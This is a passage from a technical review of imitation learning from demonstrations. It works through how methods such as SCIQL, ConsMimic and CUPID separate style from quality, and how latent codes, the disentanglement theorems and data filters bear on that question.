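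Mao and colleagues conclude that the second stage improves quality while leaving diversity about the same. But their main measure of diversity is how evenly the recorded trajectories divide among the clusters, which is a poor indicator of how differently the final policies act. In the shooting game, this measure was 0.61 without advantage weighting and 0.60 with it. They also trained a classifier to identify which of the two policies had played a game. Its accuracy fell from 97% without advantage weighting to 75% with it, where guessing would give 50%, so the second stage had made the two policies considerably more alike.

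### When a style costs reward

Petitbois and colleagues start from the conflict between a style, such as crawling, and a reward for speed. Training a crawling policy to earn more of that reward can turn it into a running policy.

Suppose that in some state, 10% of the recorded actions labelled "crawl" start to lift the robot to its feet, and these actions have an advantage 3 points higher than continuing to crawl. Advantage-weighted regression raises the share of standing up to 69% at β = 1 and 99.9% at β = 3. The policy then performs better but no longer crawls on request.

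Petitbois and colleagues observed this with SORL on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that moves in a plane. They replaced SORL's clusters with known labels, so they tested only its second stage. Using recordings in which the runner's behaviour changed partway through, they requested slow, medium and fast movement. With β = 0, the policy moved at the requested speed in 54.3% of time steps and scored 42.7 on the task. With β = 1, the task score rose to 88.2, but the policy moved at the requested speed in only 33.3% of time steps, the same share as a policy that keeps to one of the three speeds whatever is requested.

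### How SCIQL learns a requested style

Petitbois and colleagues define a style, for a given task, as the label a stretch of trajectory gets under some criterion. The criterion might be speed, with the labels "slow", "medium" and "fast". Short programs label the behaviour around each time step. Measuring the runner's speed takes only a moment of movement, but measuring the radius of a circular path takes up to 51 steps.

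This definition can include clumsiness. One criterion is how unsteadily an agent turns, so a user can request wobbly steering as easily as a left turn.

Style-Conditioned Implicit Q-Learning (SCIQL) addresses a problem with cloning from labelled data. Suppose a user asks a humanoid lying on the ground to run. The robot has to stand up first, so none of the recorded actions in that position is labelled "fast", and conditional cloning has no example to copy.

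SCIQL relabels the data to fill this gap. It pairs each recorded action with a style label drawn at random from the dataset, and gives a style reward of 1 if the label matches the behaviour at that step and 0 otherwise. It then learns a Q and a V for this reward. An action that begins to lift the robot gets no immediate reward for "fast", but it leads to states where the reward is available. The style value is higher the sooner the robot starts running. With a discount factor of 0.99, running indefinitely has a value of 60.5 if it starts after 50 steps and 36.6 if it starts after 100. SCIQL can also combine recordings, for instance one that goes from lying to standing and another from standing to running.

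A second pair of Q and V functions estimates the task return, regardless of style. Both pairs use implicit Q-learning, which shifts V from the average value of the recorded actions towards the value of the best ones. If two equally common actions have values of 0 and 10, their average is 5, but SCIQL's default setting gives a V of 7. Training can therefore aim for better-than-average behaviour without estimating the value of actions that aren't in the data.

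### The gate

SCIQL now has a style advantage and a task advantage for each action. It combines them as

ξ = A_style + σ(A_style) A_task, where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ),

and gives the action a weight of exp(βξ). The function σ acts as a gate. It is near 1 when an action helps the style and near 0 when it harms the style, so the task advantage counts most for actions that fit the request.

Suppose the requested style is crawling, and a recorded action would make the robot stand up and run. Let its style advantage be −2 and its task advantage 3. The gate is σ(−2) = 0.119, so ξ = −2 + 0.119 × 3 = −1.64. With β = 1, the weight is 0.19. Simply adding the two advantages would give 1 and a weight of 2.72, which would encourage the robot to stand up. Compare this action with two ways of continuing to crawl:

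| Action | Style advantage | Task advantage | Gate | ξ | Weight, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand up and run | −2 | 3 | 0.119 | −1.64 | 0.19 |
| Crawl efficiently | 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 1.73 | 5.65 |
| Crawl clumsily | 1 | −1 | 0.731 | 0.27 | 1.31 |

The weights are highest for efficient crawling, lower for clumsy crawling, and lowest for running. This fits the aim of Petitbois and colleagues, which is to choose the policy with the highest return among those that best match the style.

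The gate only approximates that goal, because its value never reaches zero. In the first row, a task advantage above 16.8 would make ξ positive. That is unlikely if the two advantages have similar scales, but an action with a style advantage of −0.1 needs a task advantage of only about 0.21 to bring ξ to zero. A policy could therefore drift out of the style through many small departures.

### SCIQL's scores

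Petitbois and colleagues tested SCIQL on three kinds of task. In the first, an agent moves on a plane and has to draw a target circle. In the second, HalfCheetah, the agent is rewarded for running forwards with little effort. In the third, a humanoid has to move as fast as possible. All the demonstrations came from scripted controllers and trained policies. The researchers used 52 labels across 14 criteria and trained each method five times.

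Each pair in the table gives the percentage of time steps that matched the requested style, then the task score as a normalised return. For BC-PMI, only style was measured.

| Dataset | BC-PMI | SORL, β = 0 | SORL, β = 1 | SCIQL, style only | SCIQL, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, drawn in place | 58.9 | 58.9 / 16.6 | 54.5 / 70.4 | 74.6 / 6.6 | 71.6 / 68.6 |
| Circle, after moving | 59.9 | 60.0 / 18.5 | 58.0 / 69.7 | 75.5 / 7.9 | 76.5 / 66.2 |
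| HalfCheetah, fixed behaviour | 58.1 | 53.1 / 32.1 | 44.4 / 72.8 | 78.0 / 47.6 | 78.1 / 56.5 |
| HalfCheetah, short segments | 58.9 | 48.4 / 31.9 | 41.1 / 81.3 | 78.0 / 47.0 | 60.8 / 70.0 |
| HalfCheetah, changing behaviour | 52.6 | 46.7 / 35.9 | 37.0 / 79.0 | 78.9 / 50.6 | 77.8 / 58.0 |
| Humanoid, starts standing | 79.2 | 79.4 / 14.6 | 99.1 / 16.0 | 99.6 / 19.1 | 99.6 / 31.7 |
| Humanoid, starts lying down | 44.6 | 47.7 / 5.1 | 25.4 / 29.7 | 83.5 / 11.0 | 90.8 / 15.9 |

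Gated SCIQL had the better style score on all seven datasets, while SORL at β = 1 had the better task score on six, so the choice between them depends on how much the user values style. SCIQL can also put the task first by reversing the roles of the two advantages, and this version had a higher task score than any tested setting of SORL on five datasets. To compare the whole range of trade-offs, Petitbois and colleagues measured the area of score combinations that each method's versions cover. SCIQL's area was 41% to 163% larger.

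The averages combine styles that conflict with the reward and styles that don't. In the second circle dataset, gated SCIQL turned in the requested direction 100% of the time and still had a task score of 94.4, because the agent can draw the target circle in either direction. When asked to stay in a particular part of the plane, it complied 96.0% of the time but scored only 20.1 on the task, because the target circle doesn't move and most of these requests keep the agent away from it. The humanoid's "immobile" style conflicts even more directly with the reward, which is for speed.

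The reward can also help with style. When the humanoid started standing, raising SORL's β from 0 to 1 improved the style score from 79.4% to 99.1%. Petitbois and colleagues note on their project page that SORL at β = 0 had trouble keeping the robot standing. A reward for moving probably discouraged falling, and a fallen robot can't hold its head at the requested height.

The gate failed most clearly on HalfCheetah's short segments, where it let through much of the incentive to run faster that it was supposed to hold back. Adding the task advantage cut the match with the requested speed from 96.3% to 47.6%, while the task score rose from 47.2 to 78.7. Petitbois and colleagues acknowledge that style alignment fell on this dataset.

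Much of SCIQL's lead over BC-PMI and SORL seems to come from combining relabelling with learned style values, which neither of those methods does. The values matter because relabelling alone can train the policy on mislabelled examples. A simpler version without them treated each action as a good example of any style that appeared later in the same recording. If the runner sped up and then slowed down, an action for speeding up could become an example of "slow". On the HalfCheetah dataset with changing behaviour, this version matched the style only 31.7% of the time, hardly better than cloning without labels.

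For some simple criteria, relabelling was unnecessary and slightly harmful. BC-PMI and SORL matched the requested turning direction, radius and speed in the circle tasks almost perfectly, while SCIQL's scores ranged from 82.6% to 96.1%. SCIQL reached the maximum when it used each action's own label instead of a random one.

SCIQL was also much less sensitive to wrong labels. In a HalfCheetah test using the speed and body-angle criteria, Petitbois and colleagues changed some of the labels at random. With 20% of the labels wrong, the other methods no longer followed the requested style. SCIQL with 60% wrong labels still did better on average than the other methods with correct labels. With three possible labels, the true one remains the most common until two thirds are wrong, and SCIQL learned the wrong styles beyond that point. But random errors are easier to average out than systematic ones,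 such as those made by a program that always labels late braking as "sporty".

### ConsMimic: performance first

SCIQL puts style first and looks for the best performance within it. Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality*, reverse this order. Their method, ConsMimic, maximises the style value subject to a minimum level of task performance:

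maximise v_style(π) subject to v_task(π) ≥ α v\*_task.

Here v\*_task is the best task performance found so far, and α is the fraction of it that the policy must keep. Training first optimises the task alone, which gives an initial value for v\*_task. If the policy later does better, the required level rises. ConsMimic automatically gives more weight to the task advantage when task performance is too low, and to the style advantage when it is high enough. Unlike SORL and SCIQL, ConsMimic trains in a simulator and learns from a reference motion instead of a set of style labels.

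Suppose a robot can run at 10 m/s or crawl at 5 m/s, and the reward is its speed. If the specified style is crawling, SCIQL should look for the fastest crawl. ConsMimic with α = 0.9 has to reach 9 m/s, so it can't crawl, though it might run with a slight crouch. At α = 0.5, crawling would be allowed. Setting α to 1 permits only differences that don't reduce return, which is the narrow definition of style. Lowering α also permits styles that reduce return by a limited amount.

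Wen and colleagues tested different values of α on a robot arm that had to reach a target efficiently, but whose demonstrations followed a wavy path. At α = 1, the arm ignored the demonstrations. At 0.9, its path showed some of the wave, and at 0.8 it followed the demonstrated style fully. They also tested a humanoid on stairs, using a reference motion from walking on flat ground. A policy that always gave imitation half the weight copied the motion well but failed on the stairs. ConsMimic did nearly as well on the task as a policy trained without demonstrations.

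ConsMimic was also tested on a real four-legged robot. Compared with a policy trained only on the task, it lowered average mechanical work from 1,337 to 1,143 joules and kept the feet in the air longer on each step. The energy saving is uncertain because the standard deviations were large, at 515 and 450 joules.

ConsMimic limits the performance lost by the policy as a whole, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explicitly separate the beneficial features of a demonstration from the harmful ones. Suppose a reference motion includes a lively arm swing and a slight stumble, each of which reduces task performance by 4%. At α = 0.9, both fit within the limit, so the robot may learn both. At α = 0.95, only one fits, and the robot learns whichever adds more to the style reward, which could be the stumble. SCIQL's task advantage would penalize the stumble itself, but only if the robot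 could match the requested label without stumbling.

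## Whether a learned code tracks style or quality

SCIQL and ConsMimic can separate style from performance because they use a reward, along with labels or a reference motion. A code learned from unlabelled recordings lacks this information. Several different codes can fit the same recordings equally well, and identifying which one training produced requires outside information about style and quality.

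### Four kinds of trajectory

Suppose that drivers pass a slow car on the left or right, then brake for a corner either on time (skilled) or late (clumsy). There are four kinds of trajectory: left-skilled, left-clumsy, right-skilled and right-clumsy. Each makes up a quarter of the data, and the policy has a code with two equally likely values. Assume that the policy can produce any of the four trajectories from start to finish, so when it brakes can depend on which side it passed on.

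There are exactly three ways to divide the four kinds evenly between the two values:

| Split | Code 1 | Code 2 | Information about side (nats) | Information about quality (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By side | Left-skilled, left-clumsy | Right-skilled, right-clumsy | 0.693 | 0 |
| By quality | Left-skilled, right-skilled | Left-clumsy, right-clumsy | 0 | 0.693 |
| By neither | Left-skilled, right-clumsy | Left-clumsy, right-skilled | 0 | 0 |

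Under all three splits, the trajectory determines the code, so their mutual information is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. That is the most a two-valued code can carry, so InfoGAIL's information term is at its maximum. Each code value also comes up half the time and produces its two kinds of trajectory equally often, so the policy produces each kind a quarter of the time, as the drivers did, and the discriminator has nothing to penalise. An autoencoder's bound is also the same for every split. It is −1.386 nats, with 0.693 lost to storing the code and 0.693 to the choice that the code leaves open.

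More recordings wouldn't help, because each split already fits perfectly. A code with four values could separate all four kinds, but the values would be arbitrary, so they wouldn't show which two kinds share a side or which two are good. In their plot of three circles, Li and colleagues matched the colours of the learned paths to the expert's, but they similarly note that the method itself can't identify which code goes with which circle.

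The tie between style and quality depends on the share of drivers in each group. If 80% of the drivers pass on the left, and half of the drivers on each side brake late, two equally likely codes match a split by quality but no longer match a split by side. The code is then more likely to represent quality, only because there are as many good drivers as bad ones.

### What breaks the tie in practice

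The argument leaves out the limits of real networks. A simple classifier that adds up evidence from two features, side and braking, can separate left from right or skilled from clumsy. It can't produce the third split, in which late braking counts towards code 1 for drivers on the right and towards code 2 for drivers on the left. A larger network can learn that rule, but training will probably find one of the simpler ones first. The third split is therefore unlikely, but these limits don't make the code more likely to track side than quality.

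Inferring the code from single steps can favour style over quality, or the reverse. In the earlier example, the side of the pass was visible in 40 of 100 frames, so a random frame carried 0.277 nats about a code for side. If late braking is visible in ten other frames, a random frame carries only 0.069 nats about a code for quality. InfoGAIL's single-frame network would therefore give the split by side a larger reward. If the clumsy drivers were beginners who drove far too slowly throughout, almost every frame would show it, and the split by quality would earn the larger reward.

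For a method that predicts actions, the size of the difference in actions also matters. Suppose steering is +1 or −1 for 40 steps, depending on the side, and pedal pressure is 0.5 above or below average for ten steps, depending on skill. Without information about the side, a policy that minimises squared error has an error of 1 at each of the 40 steps, so a code for side reduces the total error by 40. A code for quality reduces it by only 10 × 0.25, or 2.5. If the pedal sensor reported numbers five times as large, a code for quality would reduce the error by 62.5, more than a code for side, even though the drivers behaved the same way. Researchers usually rescale the actions before training, and this can affect what a "style" variable represents.

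### The impossibility theorem for unlabelled data

The four-trajectory example uses a discrete code. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove a similar result for continuous codes. They call a representation disentangled if changing one underlying factor changes only one number in the representation.

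Their theorem takes a list of d latent variables, with d greater than 1, whose joint density is a product of separate densities:

p(z) = p(z₁) p(z₂) … p(z_d).

It states that infinitely many invertible functions f leave this distribution unchanged, even though every number in f(z) depends on every number in z. In symbols, ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere for all i and j.

Suppose that a driver's style z₁ and skill z₂ are independent and each follow a standard Gaussian. Define two new variables,

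u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The variables u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard Gaussians. A decoder that receives them can undo the mixing and produce exactly the same driving. Raising u₁ by 1 while holding u₂ fixed raises both style and skill by 0.707. Both models give every recording the same probability, so no method can determine from the recordings alone whether the true variables are the z's or the u's. This rotation argument works only for Gaussians, but the theorem also covers distributions that a rotation would change, such as uniform ones.

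The theorem assumes that the latent variables are continuous and independent, and it places no restriction on the model that turns them into data. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result when the variables are not independent, which matters here because style and skill often go together. They also stress that the task may still be possible in practice, because real data have structure that a method with the right inductive biases might exploit. This depends on both the method and the data, so a researcher who relies on it should state the method's inductive biases.

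Their experiments suggest that the usual preferences aren't enough. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images with known factors, using six methods and 50 random seeds for each setting. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Prediction error and the evidence lower bound did not reliably show which runs had succeeded, so picking a good run required the labels that the methods were meant to do without. The same problem probably affects demonstrations, although the experiments used only images. A researcher who trains a style code once and finds that it matches the side of the pass may get a different code from another seed.

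### How an extra observed variable can help

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, show that the ambiguity can nearly disappear if each recording comes with another observed variable u, such as a class label, a time or, for demonstrations, the driver's name. The model replaces the fixed prior p(z) with a prior p(z | u) that depends on u. The rotation above then no longer works in general, because it would have to preserve every driver's distribution at once.

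Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The data are x = g(z) + noise, where g never maps two different latent values to the same output and the noise satisfies a mild technical condition.
- For each value of u, the latent variables are independent of one another, and each follows a distribution from the exponential family, which includes the Gaussian. Each distribution has k adjustable parameters, which depend on u.
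- With n latent variables, u takes at least nk + 1 values, across which the parameters vary in enough different directions.

A model that fits the data perfectly then recovers the latent variables up to a linear mixing of certain functions of them. Under somewhat stronger smoothness conditions, it recovers them up to their order and a separate rescaling of each.

For style and skill, n is 2. If each driver has their own average and spread on both variables, k is 2 and the theorem needs at least five drivers. If only the spreads differ, k is 1 and three drivers are enough. Extra drivers don't help, however, if each driver's spread in skill is the same multiple of their spread in style. And if the distributions are Gaussian and only the averages differ between drivers, the mixing can't be removed, because a rotation moves the averages but leaves the shapes of the distributions unchanged. This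 exception is awkward because some drivers being better than others, or preferring the left, is a difference in averages.

On synthetic data with five latent variables and 40 values of u, Khemakhem and colleagues' method recovered variables that correlated above 0.95 with the true ones, while three autoencoders without u failed. The guarantee holds only for continuous observations, with unlimited data and a flexible enough encoder. The researchers claimed in the published paper that it extended to discrete observations, but they found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim. The guarantee therefore does not cover a discrete choice, such as going left or right.

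Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't establish which of the two recovered numbers is skill, or whether high values are good. Someone still has to check a few recordings, much as LEOS-IL needs an expert to rule out inverted labels. LEOS-IL also uses demonstrators' names. Pan and colleagues cite a guarantee that their scores are exact if the expertise levels are known and the model is correctly specified, but that model doesn't allow for differences in style.

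### Preferences and irrationality

The theorems above concern whether training can separate two variables. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether a person's behaviour shows what they were trying to do. That goal determines whether a difference between drivers counts as style or as a lack of skill. They assume that an observer already knows the person's entire policy, so more recordings wouldn't help. The observer must split the policy into a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into actions.

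They construct three splits that work for any policy. For a driver who always brakes late, they are:

- The driver has no preferences and brakes late whatever the reward.
- The driver wants exactly what the driver does, so late braking is a perfectly executed preference.
- The driver wants the opposite and always chooses the worst available action.

The first explanation leaves the drivers with no preferences, and the second treats every difference between them as style. Armstrong and Mindermann show that such odd explanations are among the simplest available, so a preference for simplicity does not rule them out. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and planner. Any correct explanation must contain enough to compute the policy, and a few extra lines of code can produce any of the three from the policy. None of the three can therefore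 be much longer than the shortest correct explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that part, assuming a programming language in which those few lines are short. They only conjecture that the explanation people would accept is more complex. In support, they point out how much detail an account of human biases needs and how often people disagree about what is rational.

Choosing the wrong explanation of the recordings can make a robot perform badly. A policy's regret is the return it loses compared with the best possible policy. Without assumptions about the demonstrator's planner, for any policy the robot follows, there is a reward that fits the recordings and under which the policy has at least half of the largest possible regret.

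The usual reply is that people do infer one another's preferences, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong. A method can have such assumptions too. Suppose a driver brakes late with probability

1 / (1 + e^(βg)),

where g is how much the driver prefers braking on time and β, assumed positive, is how reliably the driver acts on preferences. If the driver brakes late 20% of the time, βg is ln 4, or 1.386. The preference must therefore be for braking on time, and the assumption that β is positive has excluded the driver who wants the opposite. It hasn't fixed the strength of the preference, since g could be 1.386 with β = 1 or 0.693 with β = 2. It also goes wrong for consistent mistakes. A beginner who brakes late 80% of the time would appear to like it.

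Richer assumptions can deal with some of these cases. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) models people who hold false beliefs or put too much weight on immediate rewards, and infers their preferences and biases together. Several sets of preferences can often explain the same few actions, so the method reports how plausible each set is. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) claims that knowing both the behaviour and the planner is enough to deduce the reward. This can hold only if the planner responds to rewards, and the planner of the driver with no preferences does not.

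For most robot tasks, it is easier to state the reward or label some recordings as good or bad than to infer what the demonstrators wanted. The reward or labels then set a standard for measuring quality, whether or not the demonstrators shared it. Armstrong and Mindermann's result explains why a test of a learned code needs such a standard from outside the demonstrations.

### Four tests

It makes sense to check that a policy uses a code before testing what the code means. One way is to shuffle the codes between recordings and measure how much the predictions get worse. When Kang did this with six ACT policies trained on the original images, the error changed by less than 1%, so these policies barely used their codes.

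If the policy does use its code, four tests can help to show whether the code tracks style or quality.

1. Run the policy many times under each code, from the same starting situations, and compare the average returns. Do the same for the demonstrations assigned to each code, because a policy can imitate good demonstrations badly.
2. Infer codes for people whose recordings played no part in training. Train one small classifier to predict a style label from the code and another to predict quality, and test both on further people. If the same people appear in both sets, a classifier can succeed by recognising individuals.
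3. Follow one person through practice. A code for style should stay much the same while the person's return rises, and a code for quality should move with the return. People may also change their style as they improve, so the recordings need style labels too.
4. Measure how much the code reveals about quality among people who share a style.

The last quantity is the conditional mutual information,

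I(quality; code | style) = H(quality | style) − H(quality | style, code).

It is zero if, once the style is known, the code doesn't help to predict quality.

### A code that predicts quality without measuring it

Suppose a dataset has 50 trajectories that pass on the left, 45 of them good, and 50 that pass on the right, five of them good. If the code equals the side, a classifier that predicts quality from the code is right 90% of the time. Half of all the trajectories are good, so the entropy of quality is 0.693 nats. The code provides 0.368 nats of information about quality, as much as the earlier code that matched the side of a pass nine times in ten provided about the side, and leaves 0.325 nats of uncertainty.

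But the code carries no information about quality once the side is known, because it *is* the side. Other codes would give different results on the same data:

| What the code equals | Information about quality (nats) | About quality, side known | About side, quality known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.368 | 0 | 0.325 |
| Quality | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0 |
| Neither (left-good and right-bad together) | 0 | 0.325 | 0.325 |

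The last row shows why the ordinary measure can mislead in both directions. The code in that row appears unrelated to quality, but anyone who also knows the side can determine quality exactly from the code.

The test of practice would also separate the first two codes. If one of the drivers on the right learns to brake on time, only the code for quality changes of the two.

A result of zero doesn't make the code safe to use. A policy that copies these drivers faithfully will still drive badly 90% of the time under the code for "right", since most of that code's examples are bad. A user needs the comparison of returns as well as the conditional measure, because only the comparison would reveal this.

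A result above zero is also hard to interpret if the style labels are coarse. If the labels record only the side on which a driver passes, a code that stores following distance could predict return among drivers who pass on the left, even though following distance may itself be a style. Chance also raises the result. With 100 independent recordings, a useless two-valued code would show about 0.01 nats on average, and more if the recordings came from only a few people. Shuffling the codes among people who share a style shows how large a chance result can be. Reporting several measures is safer than reporting one, because *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of Locatello and colleagues' study, found that different scores for disentanglement do not always agree.

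### Which methods have faced these tests

The table compares published experiments on the first two tests. "Passed" in the column for the intended property means the code or score predicted the property it was meant to represent. Most of these experiments did not use unseen people, so they were easier than the test described above.

| Method and data | Intended property | Predicts the intended property | Predicts the other property | Returns compared across codes |
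|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoGAIL, turning and passing | Style | Passed | Never ran | Never ran |
| InfoGAIL, runners differing only in noise | Style | No style to predict | Never ran | Failed: some codes much worse |
| Burn-InfoGAIL, four driver classes | Style | Weak pass | Never ran | Never ran |
| ACT without its KL penalty, one demonstrator | Style | Failed | Never ran | Never ran |
| SORL, shooting game | Style | Passed | Never ran | Failed: win rates differed |
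| Ess-InfoGAIL, labelled types | Behaviour type | Passed | Never ran | Never ran within a type |
| ILEED, chess | Quality | Passed, by small margins | Never ran | One policy only |
| LEOS-IL, wide range of expertise | Quality | Passed | Never ran | One policy only |
| Learning to Discern, unseen operators | Quality | Passed | Never ran | One policy only |

None of these experiments followed a person through practice or measured how much information the code carries about quality once style is known. Each experiment's column for the other property is empty mainly because of the data researchers chose. The InfoGAIL drivers differed in route, and LEOS-IL's simulated demonstrators differed only in quality, so neither dataset contained a second property for the code to capture by mistake. Operators in the Learning to Discern data probably differed in both style and quality, but the dataset had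 labels only for quality.

The two failures on returns have different explanations. The noisy runners could differ only in quality, while SORL's weaker policies may have copied a good strategy badly. Comparing the recorded players' own win rates within each cluster would help to show whether SORL's policies did so. A supplied style label can also fail the test on returns, as BC-PMI's firing-rate label did in Space Invaders.

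Among recent work, Kang's measurements come closest to a direct test of a style variable, although the recordings all came from one person and ACT had trained on them. The 2025 whiteboard-wiping study went further in one respect, by testing whether each labelled variable also affected the property that the other was meant to control. Neither study measured quality. For most of these methods, adding a few deliberately poor demonstrations of each style, labelled for both style and quality, would be enough to test whether the learned code tracks quality.

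## Which demonstrations lose weight when the policy knows the style

A method that weights demonstrations by return compares each one's return with an average return. If the policy has a style code, the method can average over demonstrations with the same code instead of over all of them. Which demonstrations then gain weight and which lose it depends on whether the code tracks style or quality.

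### One invented dataset, three sets of weights

Suppose 100 drivers go round an obstacle. Sixty take the left route and earn a return of 10. Another 20 are skilled drivers who take the right route, which is a little longer, and earn 8. The last 20 also go right but drive clumsily and earn 4. Give each demonstration the weight

w = exp( (return − group mean) / 2 ),

so that an average demonstration has a weight of 1, as in plain cloning. With everyone in one group, the mean is 8.4. Grouping by route gives means of 10 and 6, and grouping by skill gives 9.5 and 4.

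| Grouping | Left (60) | Skilled right (20) | Clumsy right (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 2.23 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| By route | 1 | 2.72 | 0.37 |
| By skill | 1.28 | 0.47 | 1 |

Giving the policy a code for the route raises the skilled minority's share of the total weight from 11% to 45%. Most of this gain comes from the left-route drivers, who no longer get extra weight for having taken the better route. The clumsy drivers also gain a little, because they are now held to a standard of 6 instead of 8.4, but they still count for less than they would in plain cloning.

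A code for skill has the opposite effect, raising the weight of the poor data and lowering that of the minority style. The clumsy drivers are all average for their group, so each has a weight of 1, nine times as much as before. The skilled right-route drivers now share a group with the left-route drivers, and their weight falls to 0.47. An empty code, like the one Kang measured in ACT, leaves everyone in one group.

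The next table shows how a policy would drive if it reproduced the weighted data exactly.

| Policy | Left | Skilled right | Clumsy right | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No code | 88% | 11% | 1% | 9.70 |
| Route code, "left" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10 |
| Route code, "right" | 0% | 88% | 12% | 7.52 |
| Skill code, "skilled" | 89% | 11% | 0% | 9.78 |
| Skill code, "clumsy" | 0% | 0% | 100% | 4 |

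On the right route, a skilled demonstration gets e², or about 7.39, times the weight of a clumsy one, whether the mean is 8.4 or 6. Changing the mean multiplies every weight in the group by the same number, which has no effect on a policy trained on that group alone. SORL trains a separate policy for each cluster, so it loses little here by estimating advantages from the whole dataset. The group mean matters when a single network with limited capacity has to fit examples of every style.

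This rule simplifies the published methods, which weight single actions by their estimated advantage. SCIQL also gates the task advantage by how well the action fits the requested style. Where the routes divide, turning right has an expected return of 6, because the estimate averages over skilled and clumsy drivers. The same formula gives every right turn a weight of 0.30, so skilled drivers' demonstrations are down-weighted more here than when the rule weighted whole recordings. A policy without a code would turn right only 8% of the time. The code matters most at this point, because after the turn the state shows which route the car is on. Good driving is then compared with other right-route driving and gets a weight of 2.72 even without a code.

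### Agreement with the majority

Without rewards, a method may treat agreement between demonstrators as a sign of quality. Pan and colleagues point out that earlier work on robust imitation assumes that most of the data come from experts. ILEED models mistakes as random actions, so it can similarly underestimate the skill of a minority that consistently acts differently.

Suppose each demonstration is weighted by the share of its group that drives the same way. Of 100 drivers, 60 take the left route and 40 take the right, 20 skillfully and 20 clumsily. If all 100 form one group, each left-route demonstration gets a weight of 0.6 and each right-route demonstration gets 0.2. If the policy knows the style, so that drivers are grouped by route, these weights become 1 and 0.5. This removes the penalty for going right, but skilled and clumsy right-route drivers still get the same weight. If 25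 of the 40 right-route drivers were clumsy, their demonstrations would get 0.625 and the skilled ones 0.375.

Agreement can rank skilled drivers above clumsy ones if the skilled drivers resemble one another and the clumsy ones do not. If the 20 clumsy drivers made four different mistakes, with five drivers making each one, their weights would fall to 0.125, while the skilled drivers' weights would stay at 0.5. This fails when the clumsy drivers share a habit such as late braking, because they then agree with one another.

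In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) tested a similar weight, larger for demonstrations that the trained policy already predicted well. It improved a peg-insertion policy, but on a square-nut task the average success rate was 79.2%, compared with 79.9% for training on all the demonstrations. They say this suggests that the unreliable strategies may not be the easiest or fastest to learn.

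Most demonstrations in a dataset can also share the same error. Bedi (2026), in *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help*, built datasets for three simulated tasks. In each dataset, 64 of the 80 demonstrations opened the gripper too early and dropped the object. Policies trained on all 80 succeeded 10.7%, 64.0% and 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.3%, 90.7% and 97.3% for policies trained on clean data. A filter that favoured typical demonstrations would keep the faulty ones. The exact rates are uncertain, since one filtered policy's success rate on the second task ranged from 0% to 100% across five training runs.

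A trusted reference set avoids that problem but can still exclude a style. In Bedi's *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026), choosing demonstrations with the best detector of defective ones led to a policy that succeeded 13.3% of the time, while choosing those close to the average path of known clean demonstrations raised the success rate to 90.0%. Using the average works when there is one good path. If 60 good drivers steer at −1 and 20 at +1, their average is −0.5, so the minority is three times as far from it as the majority. A separate average for each style would remove this difference.

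### Filters tested on successful demonstrations

*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test of whether filters discard an unusual but successful style. A robot arm had to tuck a box under a shelf. In 80 demonstrations the operator slid the box into place, and in 40 the operator first picked it up and moved it. All 120 succeeded. Before testing the trained policies, the researchers changed the box's mass distribution, which made sliding unreliable. The policy trained on the original mixture always slid the box and always failed.

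DemInf, one of the filters tested, scores demonstrations by how varied and predictable their actions are, without running the policy. It gave the pick-and-place demonstrations low scores because their movements varied more. A version of CUPID with a similar quality score made the same mistake. The policies trained on the data these filters chose kept sliding the box.

CUPID itself runs the policy and estimates how much each demonstration contributed to the results. For a demonstration ξ, the score is proportional to

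E[ R(τ) × Σ influence of ξ's actions on the actions in τ ],

averaged over test runs τ, where R is +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. The influence term estimates how much extra training on a demonstrated action would raise the probability of an action in the test run. When every run fails, the demonstrations that encouraged those actions get the lowest scores, so CUPID can work without a single success. After filtering or selecting data this way, the policies succeeded in 84% to 88% of 25 trials.

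CUPID ranked the minority's demonstrations higher here because the majority's style had stopped working. If sliding had succeeded, R would have been +1 and the same formula would have ranked the sliding demonstrations highest. CUPID therefore ranks demonstrations by their effect on performance, whatever their style. This follows from the formula, not from an experiment.

A second experiment had a similar result. The robot had to take a book from a shelf by pulling it horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. The training data linked the horizontal pull with a white background, so the policy often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top, and it succeeded only 44% of the time. CUPID raised this to 84%. The two quality-based filters favored the horizontal pull, which varied less, and barely improved the success rate.

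Demo-SCORE, a method by Chen, Lessing and colleagues, deliberately removes some successful demonstrations. It trains a policy on all the demonstrations, runs it, and trains a classifier to tell states in successful runs from states in failed ones. It then drops demonstrations whose states resemble those in failed runs. On the nut task it removed between 16% and 67% of the demonstrations, depending on the mixture, and raised average success from 79.9% to 94.4%. On a real robot it tended to drop recordings in which the operator approached a strawberry from above instead of from the side. Average success on four real-robot tasks rose by almost 30 percentage points.

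The operators had made these strategies work, but the policy couldn't copy them reliably, perhaps because a strategy was difficult or had too few examples. Chen, Lessing and colleagues mention both causes, but Demo-SCORE doesn't distinguish between them. It can therefore discard the few recordings of a style because the style is rare, when collecting more might have been better. Demo-SCORE also couldn't run on the box task, because it needs successes as well as failures.

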